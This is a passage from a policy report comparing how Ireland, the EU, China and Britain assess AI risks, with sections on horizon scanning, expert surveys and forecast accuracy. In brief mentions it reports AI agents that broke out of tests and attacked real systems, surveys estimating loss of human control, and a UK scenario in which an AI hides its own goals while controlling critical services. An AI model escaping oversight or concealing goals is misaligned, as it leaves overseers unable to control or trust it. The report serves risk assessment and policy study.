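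Unlike the British NCSC, which is part of an intelligence agency, Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre belongs to an ordinary government department. The Irish centre's *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026) covers only the cyber security risks that arise when public bodies adopt AI. It grew out of the centre's *2025 National Cyber Risk Assessment* (2025), which named evolving technology as one of three systemic risks, along with geopolitics and supply chains.

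The centre worked in five phases. Staff reviewed standards, guidelines and threat reports, then presented their design to GovCORE, a group that represents public bodies. They surveyed the group's members, interviewed some organisations at greater length, then analysed the material and wrote the assessment. The published description of the method lists no intelligence service as a contributor, although the centre used threat reports from cyber security agencies and industry.

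The survey is the weakest part. The centre invited 77 people and received 12 replies, from eight government departments and four agencies. Nine of the 12 respondents said they had policies and some basic security controls for AI. Even if they had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for that share would run from about 47% to 91%. They were not random, because people already interested in AI security are more likely to answer a survey about it.

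The answers are more useful as a list of worries. Eleven of the 12 respondents were concerned about "shadow AI", meaning staff who use AI tools without approval. A national assessment built on intelligence alone would probably miss this, because a foreign intelligence service would not tell anyone about it. Respondents most often named poor data quality and data protection as obstacles to using AI securely, followed by a shortage of skilled staff.

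The Irish assessment also mixes malicious and accidental harm more than its title suggests. In one scenario, a disgruntled employee feeds false data into an AI system that manages an electricity grid, which leads to local shortages and overloads. In another, spies tamper with an old AI system just before a water company retires it, and nobody notices the contamination that follows. But the case studies include two systems that failed without being attacked. The American property company Zillow lost about $300 million after its pricing model wrongly predicted the housing market, and a charity's chatbot gave harmful dieting advice after an update.

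The centre could combine the two because it asked what might go wrong at each stage of an AI system's life, from design to retirement. Poor testing and a hostile insider can both corrupt a system during maintenance, and the same monitoring might catch both. This method suits a department about to buy an AI tool. It would be less useful to a government that wants to compare the risks of AI with those of a pandemic, because the centre lists 23 risks by stage without ranking them. The list also leaves out attacks in which criminals use AI against organisations that don't use it themselves.

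Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre promises in *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector* to review its AI documents as threats and conditions change, but gives no date. Its wider cyber assessment came out in 2022 and again in 2025.

### The assessment the European Union promised

In its *European Preparedness Union Strategy* (March 2025), the European Commission admitted that the EU had no integrated assessment of risks, threats and how one crisis can set off another. The first of the strategy's 30 key actions was for the Commission and the High Representative, who conducts the EU's foreign policy, to write a comprehensive assessment covering every sector and every kind of hazard.

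The plan combines almost everything that the British and American systems keep separate. It would use scientific research, satellite data, early-warning systems, national assessments and information from businesses. Intelligence would come through the Single Intelligence Analysis Capacity (SIAC), the EU's joint civilian and military analysis unit, which is meant to be the single point of entry for intelligence from member states. The results would inform the commissioners' discussions on security.

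The EU has no spy service of its own, so SIAC depends on what national agencies decide to send it. The Commission promised to strengthen the unit by the end of 2025. The European Commission (2026) again proposed more staff and resources for it, which could mean either that a further increase was planned or that the promised one was late.

It is unclear whether the comprehensive assessment exists yet. The action plan attached to the European Commission's *Preparedness Union Strategy* (2025) set a target of 2026, and the Commission repeated that date in a later progress report. PreventionWeb's *Analysis of risks Europe is facing* describes a study of 47 risks that was meant to provide a scientific basis for the strategy.

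At a civil protection conference in Brussels in early November 2026, the commissioner for preparedness presented advice on surviving the first 72 hours of a crisis, teaching preparedness in schools and helping people with disabilities. EUbusiness' *EU issues guidelines on how Europeans can prepare for a crisis* (2026), a detailed account of the announcements, does not mention the comprehensive assessment. But the Commission had promised to show the assessment to the European Parliament and the Council only "when relevant", so a restricted version could already be in use.

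If it is late, national politics may be part of the reason. The think tank bst europe counted only eight member states that wanted a stronger EU role in preparedness. *Not just an addendum* (2026), from the EU's security research institute, EUISS, attributes Europe's fragmented preparations partly to differing views of the threats and worries about national powers. It also finds that governments share too little information and that civilian and military bodies still work too separately. The institute points to Sweden's "total defence" and Finland's "comprehensive security" as models because both aim to plan for civilian and military emergencies together.

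### The assessment the European Union has

EU governments have meanwhile completed a different assessment, the Council of the European Union's *Common Understanding* (2026). Dated 9 July, it describes the threats facing the EU in 20 pages. It grew out of the EU's 2022 defence plan, the Strategic Compass. The EU's diplomatic service, EEAS (2026), reviewed that plan and called the development of a common threat assessment one of its key successes.

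The Council's text describes AI mainly as an aid to hostile actors and an area of rivalry. Governments agreed that AI makes military, economic and political threats faster and more effective, that it speeds up organised crime, and that whoever leads in AI will gain lasting advantages in power. They came closest to describing AI itself as a hazard when they said that its use in underwater drones brings vulnerabilities as well as opportunities. They did not discuss faulty AI in hospitals, lost jobs or loss of control. The American intelligence agencies' assessment in March had much the same focus.

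The Council's text is joint in the demanding sense that 27 governments accepted it, but it also shows how the need for agreement can weaken an assessment. Fiott (2026), a Brussels defence scholar, thinks the text loses credibility because it never mentions Greenland, despite the American interest in annexing the island. Fiott also argues that its "360-degree" approach is partly meant to let every member state find its own worries in the text. An assessment written that way can list dangers well without giving a clear idea of which matter most.

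Fiott also complains that the Council mixed recommendations into what should have been an analysis of threats. The objection is reasonable for a short public document, where a call for stronger partnerships takes up space without describing the threat. It applies less to a risk register, which is partly meant to record who is responsible for each risk and how they plan to handle it.

### What the AI Act leaves out

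The EU's best evidence on frontier models should come from the AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk and puts separate duties on the companies behind the most capable general-purpose models. A company must notify the Commission when a model meets the test for "systemic risk". The Act presumes this when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The company must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks it poses at EU level, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents.

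The Act defines systemic risk broadly, as serious harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that comes from a model's advanced capabilities and can spread widely. The code of practice that companies can use to show compliance gives particular attention to four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. A civilian regulator, the Commission's AI Office, therefore receives evidence on subjects that an intelligence agency would consider part of its remit.

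These are also the dangers people disagree about most. *Europe needs a more strategic approach for tackling AI risks* (2026), a commentary from the think tank CEPS, describes an increasingly divisive debate in which some warn of weapons, cyber attacks and systems that pursue their own goals. A regulator with test results can at least narrow the disagreement about what current models can do.

But the Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army, an intelligence agency or a private contractor. It also leaves member states' powers over national security untouched, in line with the EU treaties, which make national security each state's own responsibility.

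The Act's exclusion depends on how someone uses a system, so a company that sells a general-purpose model to hospitals and banks keeps its duties even if an army buys the model too. However, regulators lose evidence from the excluded use. Suppose an army and a hospital group use separate versions of the same AI product to manage supplies, and the army's version starts ordering the wrong items. The Act does not require the army to tell the AI Office, and the hospitals could run into the same fault months later.

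The larger split is between evidence of capability, which companies give the AI Office, and evidence of intent, which national intelligence services hold. The Act does not oblige the services to share their evidence, and they would have good reason to refuse, since sharing it with a civilian office that deals with companies every day could expose secret sources. Model evaluations also don't automatically go to SIAC, which has to explain to governments what the technology means for their enemies.

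The Act doesn't prevent voluntary sharing, and the promised comprehensive assessment would be the obvious place for it. The Commission's description of that assessment mentions existing EU-level assessments as a source, which could include the AI Office's work, but doesn't name AI or the AI Office. If that work is left out, the combined assessment could cover nearly everything else but lack the evidence the EU put the most effort into collecting.

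### China's emergency planning and the incident channel

Chinese officials have moved further than most towards treating AI as an emergency. China's national emergency response plan, revised in early 2025, lists AI security alongside natural disasters and epidemics among the dangers that officials must prepare for. The British government does not yet have an emergency entry for AI. However, a national plan like China's assigns duties without stating how likely officials think an AI emergency is or what it would look like.

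In September 2025, China's national cybersecurity standards committee and its partners published a second version of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists risks from biased output to loss of control. On 3 November 2026, the economic planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the ifeng news article *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. This life-cycle approach is close to Ireland's, but standards can bind AI developers, while the Irish centre can only make recommendations.

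Standards may produce evidence for a risk assessment, but they don't amount to one. Officials can compare large models that have all passed the same test, but someone must still judge which failures would hurt the country most. In November 2026 an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. An essay has no risk score, scenario or responsible ministry attached, so it is better evidence of which worries the leadership allows people to voice than of what ministries are preparing for.

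China has not made public whether its intelligence services contribute to any joint assessment of AI. The central leadership has the authority to order security and civilian bodies to work on one, but local officials and companies may hesitate to report failures in a technology that the state is promoting.

China also has a new way to exchange information with the United States. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

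The channel could help most when it is hard to tell a threat from a hazard. If an AI agent from one country damaged a power company in the other, the victim might first suspect a deliberate attack. A quick message that a company had lost control of a test could prevent a dangerous response, if the victim believed it. A government that had ordered the attack would also have reason to send that message, so the sender would need to offer something the other side could check, such as technical details that help stop the agent.

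It is unclear what the two governments will count as an incident, who will answer the messages, and whether civilian bodies will see them. Even a channel that works well would carry only facts about single events, so each country would still judge the overall risk by itself, with its own evidence and suspicions about the other.

### Joint judgements and parallel ones

| Place | Who writes the assessment | Role of intelligence services | How AI appears | Revision | What is public |
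|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | A network of seven bodies; for AI, three security bodies | Co-authors of both | A separate analysis, arranged by national interest | General analysis 2022, trends 2024, AI 2024 | All three documents |
| Singapore | Agencies with a shared platform and a risk register | Not public | In ministers' statements; register entries unknown | Scenario planning tied to the yearly budget | General descriptions |
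| Switzerland | Federal Office for Civil Protection | Publish their own yearly report | No entry in the 2020 edition | Every few years | The analysis |
| Canada | Several bodies, each with its own document | Write the cyber threat assessment | An aid to attackers; a possible future disruption | Cyber assessment every two years | All three kinds of document |
| Ireland | National Cyber Security Centre | None named | Cyber risks of AI in public bodies | "As threats evolve", without a date | The full assessment |
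| European Union | Member states in the Council; a combined assessment due from the Commission | Supply intelligence through SIAC | An aid to hostile actors and a field of rivalry | Threat assessments in 2021 and 2026 | An edited threat assessment |
| China | Central authorities and ministries | Not public | In emergency planning and safety standards | Emergency plan revised in 2025 | Plans and standards, but no known scored assessment |

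Only the Dutch network clearly produces a single judgement written jointly by intelligence services and civilian researchers, and it did not write the main Dutch analysis of AI. The Council's assessment is also a single judgement, but it is about adversaries. The Irish centre considers attacks and accidents together, but it reaches its conclusions alone and from mostly civilian evidence. Canada and Switzerland publish their intelligence and civil protection assessments separately. Singapore may well form a joint view inside government, but outsiders cannot check whether it does.

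Joint authorship has a drawback that the table doesn't show. When seven Dutch bodies or 27 European governments sign one text, readers can't tell whether they all believed it or whether the doubters gave way. This hardly matters for floods, because the signatories share decades of records. Experts disagree much more about AI, so a joint text that shows no disagreement could hide the most important thing its signatories know. Canada's separate documents are harder to use, but readers can at least find the differences between them.

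A network like the Dutch one could avoid this by publishing its disagreements along with its conclusions. For instance, the NCTV could ask all seven bodies to redo the 2024 AI analysis and record where the health and economics researchers rank the dangers differently from the intelligence services. The network already exists, so the NCTV could commission this work without creating a new institution.

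## How does horizon scanning for AI work, and how accurate has it been?

Governments use horizon scanning to notice dangers early, because a national risk assessment can include only the dangers that somebody has noticed. Its record on AI is mixed. British officials were right about the direction of most near-term risks in 2023, but forecasters in general greatly underestimated how fast AI's abilities would grow.

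### From a signal to an owner

The Government Office for Science says in *A brief guide to futures thinking and foresight* that horizon scanning covers opportunities as well as risks and looks "beyond the Parliamentary term", which lasts up to five years. In *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), the office describes five steps for officials: recruiting scanners, choosing sources, collecting signals, analysing them and writing up the results.

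AI's growing skill at hacking shows how this could work. Cybench is a test built from hacking competitions. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecaster expected the top score to reach 62% by the end of 2025, but it reached 82%. The example below illustrates how a scanning team could handle such a result, not what British officials did.

To collect signals, the office suggests starting with no more than ten scanners from varied backgrounds. Each writes roughly one page a week explaining what a signal is, how it relates to policy and why it matters, so a team of ten has about 60 pages after six weeks. In one of those pages, a scanner would report the Cybench score and explain that forecasters had missed it by 20 percentage points.

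Scanners keep ideas that seem irrelevant at first, so most of the filtering comes later. Someone then has to check the original source to see, for example, whether a test's solutions had leaked into a model's training data, or whether the puzzles in a cybersecurity competition resemble real networks. A strict filter would remove many false leads but also some of the most useful signals, which often look weak early on. The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning*, a working paper that draws on 129 scanning exercises, reports that early signals are persistently hard to interpret.

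Scanners can group their pages by standard categories, such as political, economic and technological, or by themes that emerge from the pages. Under "technological", the Cybench score might end up beside a page on batteries. Grouped by theme, it could appear with the NCSC's finding that attackers were already using newly disclosed flaws within days, and a hospital's complaint about medical scanners it cannot update. The hospital page connects the test score to a risk to patients, and only somebody who knows hospitals would have written it.

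**Judging importance.** The team scores each development from 1 to 5 for likelihood and impact, places it on a grid, and picks perhaps four to eight for its report. The office labels likely, high-impact developments "vital for planning". It puts unlikely but severe ones under "medium to low risks", although it tells scanners to cover these too. A team that judged fully automated hacking unlikely in 2025 could therefore have followed the method correctly and still ranked it below a more routine problem.

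The official procedure is weakest at handing findings over to decision makers. The office advises scanners to plan how they will use their findings and to involve decision makers from the start, but its fifth step ends with a written summary that nobody has to answer. Cuhls (2019) argues in *Horizon Scanning in Foresight* that scanning is only one part of foresight, a broader process with more participants. The hacking signal would need to go to the NCSC and to the lead department for each cyber risk, with a deadline for saying whether it changes their scores. A six-month deadline would be quick for many departments but might still be too slow. Models beat the Cybench forecast in 2025, and AISI reported on Mythos in April 2026, less than four months after that year ended.

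### A government scanning team

The Government Office for Science also runs a scanning team. In *Building our vision for government technology scanning* (2021), the office said that it had been scanning for emerging technologies for over 25 years and that its team aimed to improve the government's understanding of future technologies. *Finding the technologies that matter* (2022) describes how its Technology and Science Insights team was updating a list of priority technologies. The team starts with data analysis and then speaks to experts, and it used the post to invite people with relevant knowledge to get in touch.

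An open invitation costs little and can reach people officials have never heard of. But it tends to attract people with spare time or something to promote, and it will miss most of what staff at AI companies and intelligence agencies know but cannot discuss.

A list of technologies may also be too coarse for AI. Governments already know that AI matters, so ministers learn nothing new from seeing it on a priority list. It is more useful for them to learn that a model can now do a specific thing it could not do last year. *Scanning the horizon for the next technology surprise* (2025), the office's article for the trade association techUK, defines a "technology surprise" as a disruptive and unexpected development in science or technology. New AI capabilities can meet that definition repeatedly, even while AI is on the list.

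Departments can also scan for themselves. *Weak signals and trend analysis* (2025) is a case study of Defra, the environment and food department, whose futures team commissioned outside help in 2024 and 2025 while building up its own scanning. Such a team knows which farms and flood defences depend on software, but it would probably see too few AI signals to recognise a pattern. This is a reason for departments to pool what they collect.

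### How officials gather expert judgement

When there are few past events to count, officials ask experts. In a Delphi exercise, the experts answer anonymously over several rounds, seeing one another's answers between rounds. The Government Office for Science recommends 12 to 16 participants. In the first round each suggests about ten issues, in the second they pick the most important from the combined list, and in the third they rank the leading ones. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a prominent expert, but the repeated rounds can push answers towards the middle. The office also warns officials not to discard low-ranked issues, because they may point to future controversies.

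The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) lets experts argue more. Each expert first studies the question and privately gives the lowest and highest plausible values and a best guess. The group then compares and discusses the answers, everyone privately makes a second estimate, and a facilitator combines the second estimates. The discussion mainly reveals where experts have read the question differently and is not meant to make them agree. For example, one expert may take "loss of control" to mean a brief malfunction and another a permanent one.

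Forecasting tournaments also test how accurate each forecaster is. Organisers ask questions that will have a clear answer by a set date, then score the forecasts. One common measure, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 90% to something that happened scores 0.01, and one who gave it 50% scores 0.25. Organisers can then rely more on people with good records. This doesn't work well for catastrophes, because a forecast about 2050 can't be scored in time to help choose forecasters in 2026.

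In all three methods, someone usually combines the answers at the end, and the choice of average can change a risk's score, as it did with the earlier estimates of 0.1% and 10%. Suppose five experts put the chance of an AI disaster over the next five years at 0.01%, 0.1%, 2%, 5% and 30%.

| Way of combining | Result | Likelihood score in the UK register |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 7.4% | 4 |
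| Median (the middle answer) | 2% | 3 |
| Geometric mean (the fifth root of the five answers multiplied together) | 0.8% | 2 |

The ordinary mean depends mostly on the highest answer, and it falls to 1.8% without the expert who said 30%. The geometric mean is sensitive to very low answers, and a single zero would make it zero. The median ignores how extreme the outer answers are, which protects against a careless expert but also discounts one who has seen something the others have not. An official who needs an expected loss has a good case for using the ordinary mean, because it gives weight to the possibility that the most worried expert is right. Officials should publish all five answers, whichever average they use.

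The accuracy of a pooled forecast also depends on whose forecasts are included. In a Metaculus tournament described in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the ten best AI forecasting programs, pooled, finished almost level with ten professional human forecasters, while a pool of all 274 programs did far worse. Such programs could let a scanning team update its forecasts cheaply every week. However, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) cautions that researchers still have to learn how far the programs' success extends beyond standard questions. The programs are untested on questions about how one event would change the chance of another, which risk assessors ask constantly.

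### What 272 AI experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent exercise of this kind. It is a Delphi study that recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or comparable damage to things such as democracy or privacy.

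The experts estimated that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments took no further measures against AI risks. The highest estimates were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21% for weapons and cyber attacks, and 18% for concentration of power. With practical, cost-effective measures in place, the experts still put all 24 risks at 5% or more and five above 10%, including unemployment and inequality, and environmental harm.

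There are several reasons not to copy these alarming numbers into a risk register. They are arithmetic means. If four-fifths of a panel put the probability of a catastrophe at 1% and the rest put it at 50%, the mean is 10.8%, although most of the panel thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about the catastrophic end of the scale. Some of the 18 risks may also be below 10%. The estimate for false information, for example, was 12.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.9% to 18.1%.

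The definition of a catastrophe also makes the estimates harder to interpret, because it treats a million deaths and a loss of $100 billion as equally severe. That equates each death with $100,000, far less than the millions that rich countries typically spend, or consider worth spending, to prevent one. An expert who expected a huge financial loss and no deaths could therefore give the same answer as one who expected a pandemic. Both events would score 5 in the British register, but they call for different preparations. The percentages also can't be added together, because the risks overlap. An AI-assisted biological weapon, for example, fits under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

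Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. People who specialise in a danger are often more worried about it than others are. Of the 826 people invited through trackable channels, 163 completed the survey, and other participants volunteered. Only 12 participants reported working for a government. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do. Participants in earlier tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but they were estimating a far worse event that kills some 800 million people.

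The ranking is probably more useful than the percentages. Experts put weapons and cyber attacks near the top alongside concentrated power and false information, so a register built only from a security agency's concerns would omit part of what they fear most. They judged information, finance and national security to be the most vulnerable sectors.

### What 111 security practitioners expect

Few government officials took part in the Delphi study, but 87% of the 111 Americans surveyed for *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, collected the responses between 30 April and 15 July 2026.

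Most respondents (72%) put misuse by adversaries among their top three threats from advanced AI, and 51% included automated disinformation, as one would expect from people who have spent their careers studying adversaries. But 39% chose people gradually giving up decisions to AI systems, the same share that chose security flaws in AI systems. The median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%.

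Answers varied widely around the median, with the middle half running from 15% to 75%. A quarter of respondents were at or below the middle of band 4 on the British scale. The question also covers outcomes short of disaster, because an AI system could escape control briefly and do little damage. A quarter of respondents put the probability of catastrophe by 2050 at 10% or more. Among those who gave both an estimate of the risk of catastrophe and the level they found acceptable, 61% put the risk at or above that level.

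The respondents already had an interest in the subject, and more than 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger controls on AI, paid for the survey. The survey is also not fully independent of the Delphi study, because Tkeshelashvili is one of that study's many co-authors. It closed on 15 July, days before the first of several companies and institutes disclosed that AI agents had broken out of their tests and attacked real systems, so alarm at those reports did not raise the answers.

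Both groups rank deliberate misuse among the top risks, and many people in each take loss of control seriously. This weakens the idea that only technologists worry about loss of control, or that security officials worry only about hostile actors, but it is poor evidence for any particular estimate of how likely these risks are.

### Scoring the British assessment of 2023

The British government has made at least one set of predictions about AI that is old enough to check. In October 2023 it published *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025*, which covers systems that create text, images and other content. Officials drew on intelligence assessments, research and expert opinion, but excluded military risks. They used intelligence analysts' standard phrases for probability, so some of their judgements can be scored.

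| Judgement | Stated likelihood | By the end of 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pace of AI development slows | "Unlikely" (25–35%) | It did not slow | Right, if too cautious |
| Companies release larger, better language models | "Almost certainly" (95–100%) | They did | Right, but easy |
| Open models overtake the leading commercial ones | "Highly unlikely" (10–20%) | They came closer but stayed behind | Right |
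| AI helps less skilled attackers do more | "Almost certainly" (95–100%) | It did | Right |
| AI fully automates hacking | "Unlikely" (25–35%) | Not quite | Right, but not for long |
| AI mostly amplifies existing risks | "More likely" than new ones | Most known harm took familiar forms, such as fraud | Right |
| Digital risks do the most harm | No figure | Probably true | Probably right |
| Physical supply chains still hinder sophisticated terrorist attacks | "Almost certainly" (95–100%) | No such AI-assisted attack is publicly known | Right, as far as anyone can tell |
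| Political and social risks become as significant as digital ones | No figure | No common measure exists | Unclear |
| Criminals adopt AI as fast as the public | "Highly likely" (80–90%) | No comparable counts exist | Cannot be scored |
| Criminals use AI to create novel malware | "Less likely", no figure | Depends on what counts as novel | Cannot be scored |
| Physical risks rise as AI enters infrastructure | "Likely" (55–75%) | No starting level to compare with | Cannot be scored |
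| AI speeds up fields such as quantum computing | "Realistic possibility" (40–50%) | Either outcome would fit | Cannot be scored |

Eight of the 13 judgements held up and none was clearly wrong, which is a respectable result for a fast-moving subject. But several were easy to get right, and officials worded others so loosely that no event could have contradicted them. They also said that unanticipated threats would "almost certainly" emerge, which is true of nearly any technology.

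The judgement on hacking is the most instructive because it was right for the period officials chose but would have been wrong about seven months later. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to carry out most of a spying campaign, which was close to full automation, but people still stepped in at a few decision points. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the incidents of July and August 2026 then showed that AI could hack autonomously from start to finish. A hospital that bought equipment in 2023 expected to use it well beyond 2025, so the years after the assessment period mattered most to its managers.

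"Unlikely" also meant a 25–35% chance, which is high for something so serious. Many readers would have found the word reassuring, but if fully automated hacking had arrived in 2025, the officials could fairly have said they had given it about a one in three chance.

The assessment's biggest omission is AI systems that act harmfully without a human attacker. On this subject, it only mentions risks from the unpredictability of AI. A companion paper on frontier AI, which looked ahead to 2030, did discuss loss of control. This split was reasonable in 2023, but it meant that the danger that surfaced in 2026 was discussed in the paper about the more distant future.

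### The record of AI forecasts

Specialist forecasters faced a harder test because they gave numbers. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they predicted for the next six months usually took six to 18 months.

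Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. In August 2025 Todd, who expected faster progress than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September of that year. In December 2024 the median forecast from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

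Todd gives two reasons for predicting slower progress than occurred. Progress had sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the new trend and the old one. Todd also underestimated the effect of steady exponential growth on test scores. If one advance doubles a score from 2% to 4%, a similar advance can take it from 10% to 20%, not just to 12%.

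Some forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI found that median forecasts for 2025 were close on several benchmarks, including FrontierMath, where the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Those forecasters were predicting only a year ahead and knew about a recent jump in the scores. Most forecasters also expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output by now, and Todd agrees that they were right.

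Todd chose which forecasts to score and writes a newsletter about advanced AI, so his review is not neutral. The forecasting errors are also related, because a single surge in general ability raised scores in mathematics, programming and hacking together. A dozen wrong forecasts may therefore reflect one mistake, which was to underestimate that surge. If progress slowed, forecasters could overestimate it instead.

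The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows how quickly a forecast can become outdated. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked its panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, the evaluator METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. About 85% of the predicted rise had therefore occurred with more than seven months of the year left.

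The same experts gave 2050 as their median date for AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, assuming it arrives this century. They were predicting when most of the panel would agree that it had arrived, which could be later than the arrival itself. The institute had to revise an earlier report because of a similar confusion between forecasting events and forecasting other people's answers, according to a discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*. Superforecasters, who had been the most wrong, had raised their estimates of AI's overall impact by about twice as much as the experts since summer 2025.

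### The cost of errors and false alarms

Forecasters underestimated what AI can do, but they have been about right so far on jobs and economic output, and nobody can yet score their estimates of catastrophe. This record does not justify raising every AI risk in the national assessment. A department assessing cyber attacks should assume that abilities its experts expect in two or three years could arrive within one. Departments have less reason to bring forward their dates for unemployment, because employers take time to change how they work even when the technology is ready.

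Scanning early and widely will also produce more false alarms. Suppose a team issues 20 warnings a year and only one is real. That threat would cause £1 billion of damage, and an early response would prevent half of it. If each response costs £10 million, the government spends £200 million responding to all 20 warnings and prevents £500 million of damage. It breaks even at £25 million per response and loses money above that.

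A sensible first response to a weak signal is one that takes little effort, such as asking hospitals which systems they could not update within a week. Closing a service or withdrawing a useful tool requires much better evidence. In the 2023 assessment, officials warned that poor understanding and disproportionate public anxiety could stop people from adopting AI and gaining some of its benefits. Repeated false alarms would also lead departments to ignore later warnings.

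Officials often struggle to tell afterwards whether a warning was false. When NHS England made most of its public code private in 2026, nobody had reported any harm. If attackers never exploit that code, their absence won't show whether the closure prevented an attack or was unnecessary. Officials can learn from such decisions only if they record beforehand what they expect to happen, how likely they think it is and by when.

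Security agencies and hospitals also face different consequences from warnings. An agency that misses an attack will face an inquiry, but one that warns too often faces few consequences. A hospital that cancels appointments to install an urgent update is disrupted immediately. If each decides alone, the agency will therefore tend to warn too readily and the hospital will tend to wait too long, so both should help decide how strong a signal has to be before anyone acts on it.

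## How do governments plan for AI risks whose probability nobody can state?

Officials can scan for signals and pool expert forecasts and still not have a probability that the experts would accept. Planners call it deep uncertainty when experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the range of outcomes. There is no long record of losing control over AI to estimate a probability from, and averaging the answers of the five experts in the earlier example would not make them agree.

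Mengesha and colleagues describe the usual approach as "predict-then-act", in which officials rank the risks and then prepare for those with the highest expected harm. The alternative is to look for preparations that would work in many different futures, and to adjust them as events unfold. Bank supervisors do something similar when they check whether a bank would survive a severe recession. They do this without first agreeing how likely the recession is. American defence planners and Dutch flood engineers use related methods.

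Scenarios and capability planning supplement likelihood scoring. Governments still need likelihoods to divide a budget, and for storms and power cuts the data are fairly good. For an AI disaster, the score may depend mostly on which expert the official listened to. Scenarios let departments test a policy against several possible futures, and capability planning lists what the state would need to be able to do.

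### Britain's AI Scenarios 2030

The Government Office for Science made its first AI scenarios in a hurry in 2023, for that November's AI Safety Summit. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), made public only in April 2025, starts from five "critical uncertainties", or factors that are very important and very hard to predict. They are AI's capability, who owns and has access to it, its safety, how widely people use it, and geopolitics.

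For each of the five uncertainties, officials described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 possible combinations. They then checked every outcome against every other and removed combinations that made no sense, a technique called morphological analysis. One such combination would be a world in which AI is barely useful but runs almost everything. Thirteen combinations remained, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. Because they did not vote on likelihood, the number of scenarios that contain a particular danger does not indicate its probability.

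More than 70 experts contributed to the 2023 work. The office warned that it might have missed some evidence or perspectives because it worked quickly. It also left out any largely benign future, and any new British policy, so that departments would have problems to solve.

The office rewrote the scenarios with AISI and DSIT and published the new set on 15 June 2026. Thirteen security and civilian departments and agencies took part in the workshops, including the Ministry of Defence, the Home Office, the Treasury and the health and education departments. GCHQ and MI5 are not on the published list, so any knowledge of hostile actors they contributed must have come through other departments.

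The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) broadly keeps the original uncertainties and adds a sixth by separating job losses from how widely people use AI. It scores the five new scenarios as follows.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
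| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores run from the lowest plausible outcome for 2030 to the highest, so a capability score of 1 still means AI much more capable than that of mid-2026. The scores don't measure likelihood, and the office gives no probability for any scenario. It expects the real future to combine scenarios or move from one to another.

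AI progress slows in Slow Burn and Open Frontier. In Slow Burn, defences mostly keep up with attackers. In Open Frontier, models that anyone can download and modify come close to the best commercial ones, and attackers generally stay ahead. In Augmented Growth, AI can do most of what a remote office worker does, but people still supervise it and the labour market adapts. AI is equally capable in Transformation Economy, but two American companies dominate and British unemployment reaches recession levels. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost all cognitive tasks, and the leading system controls critical services while hiding goals of its own.

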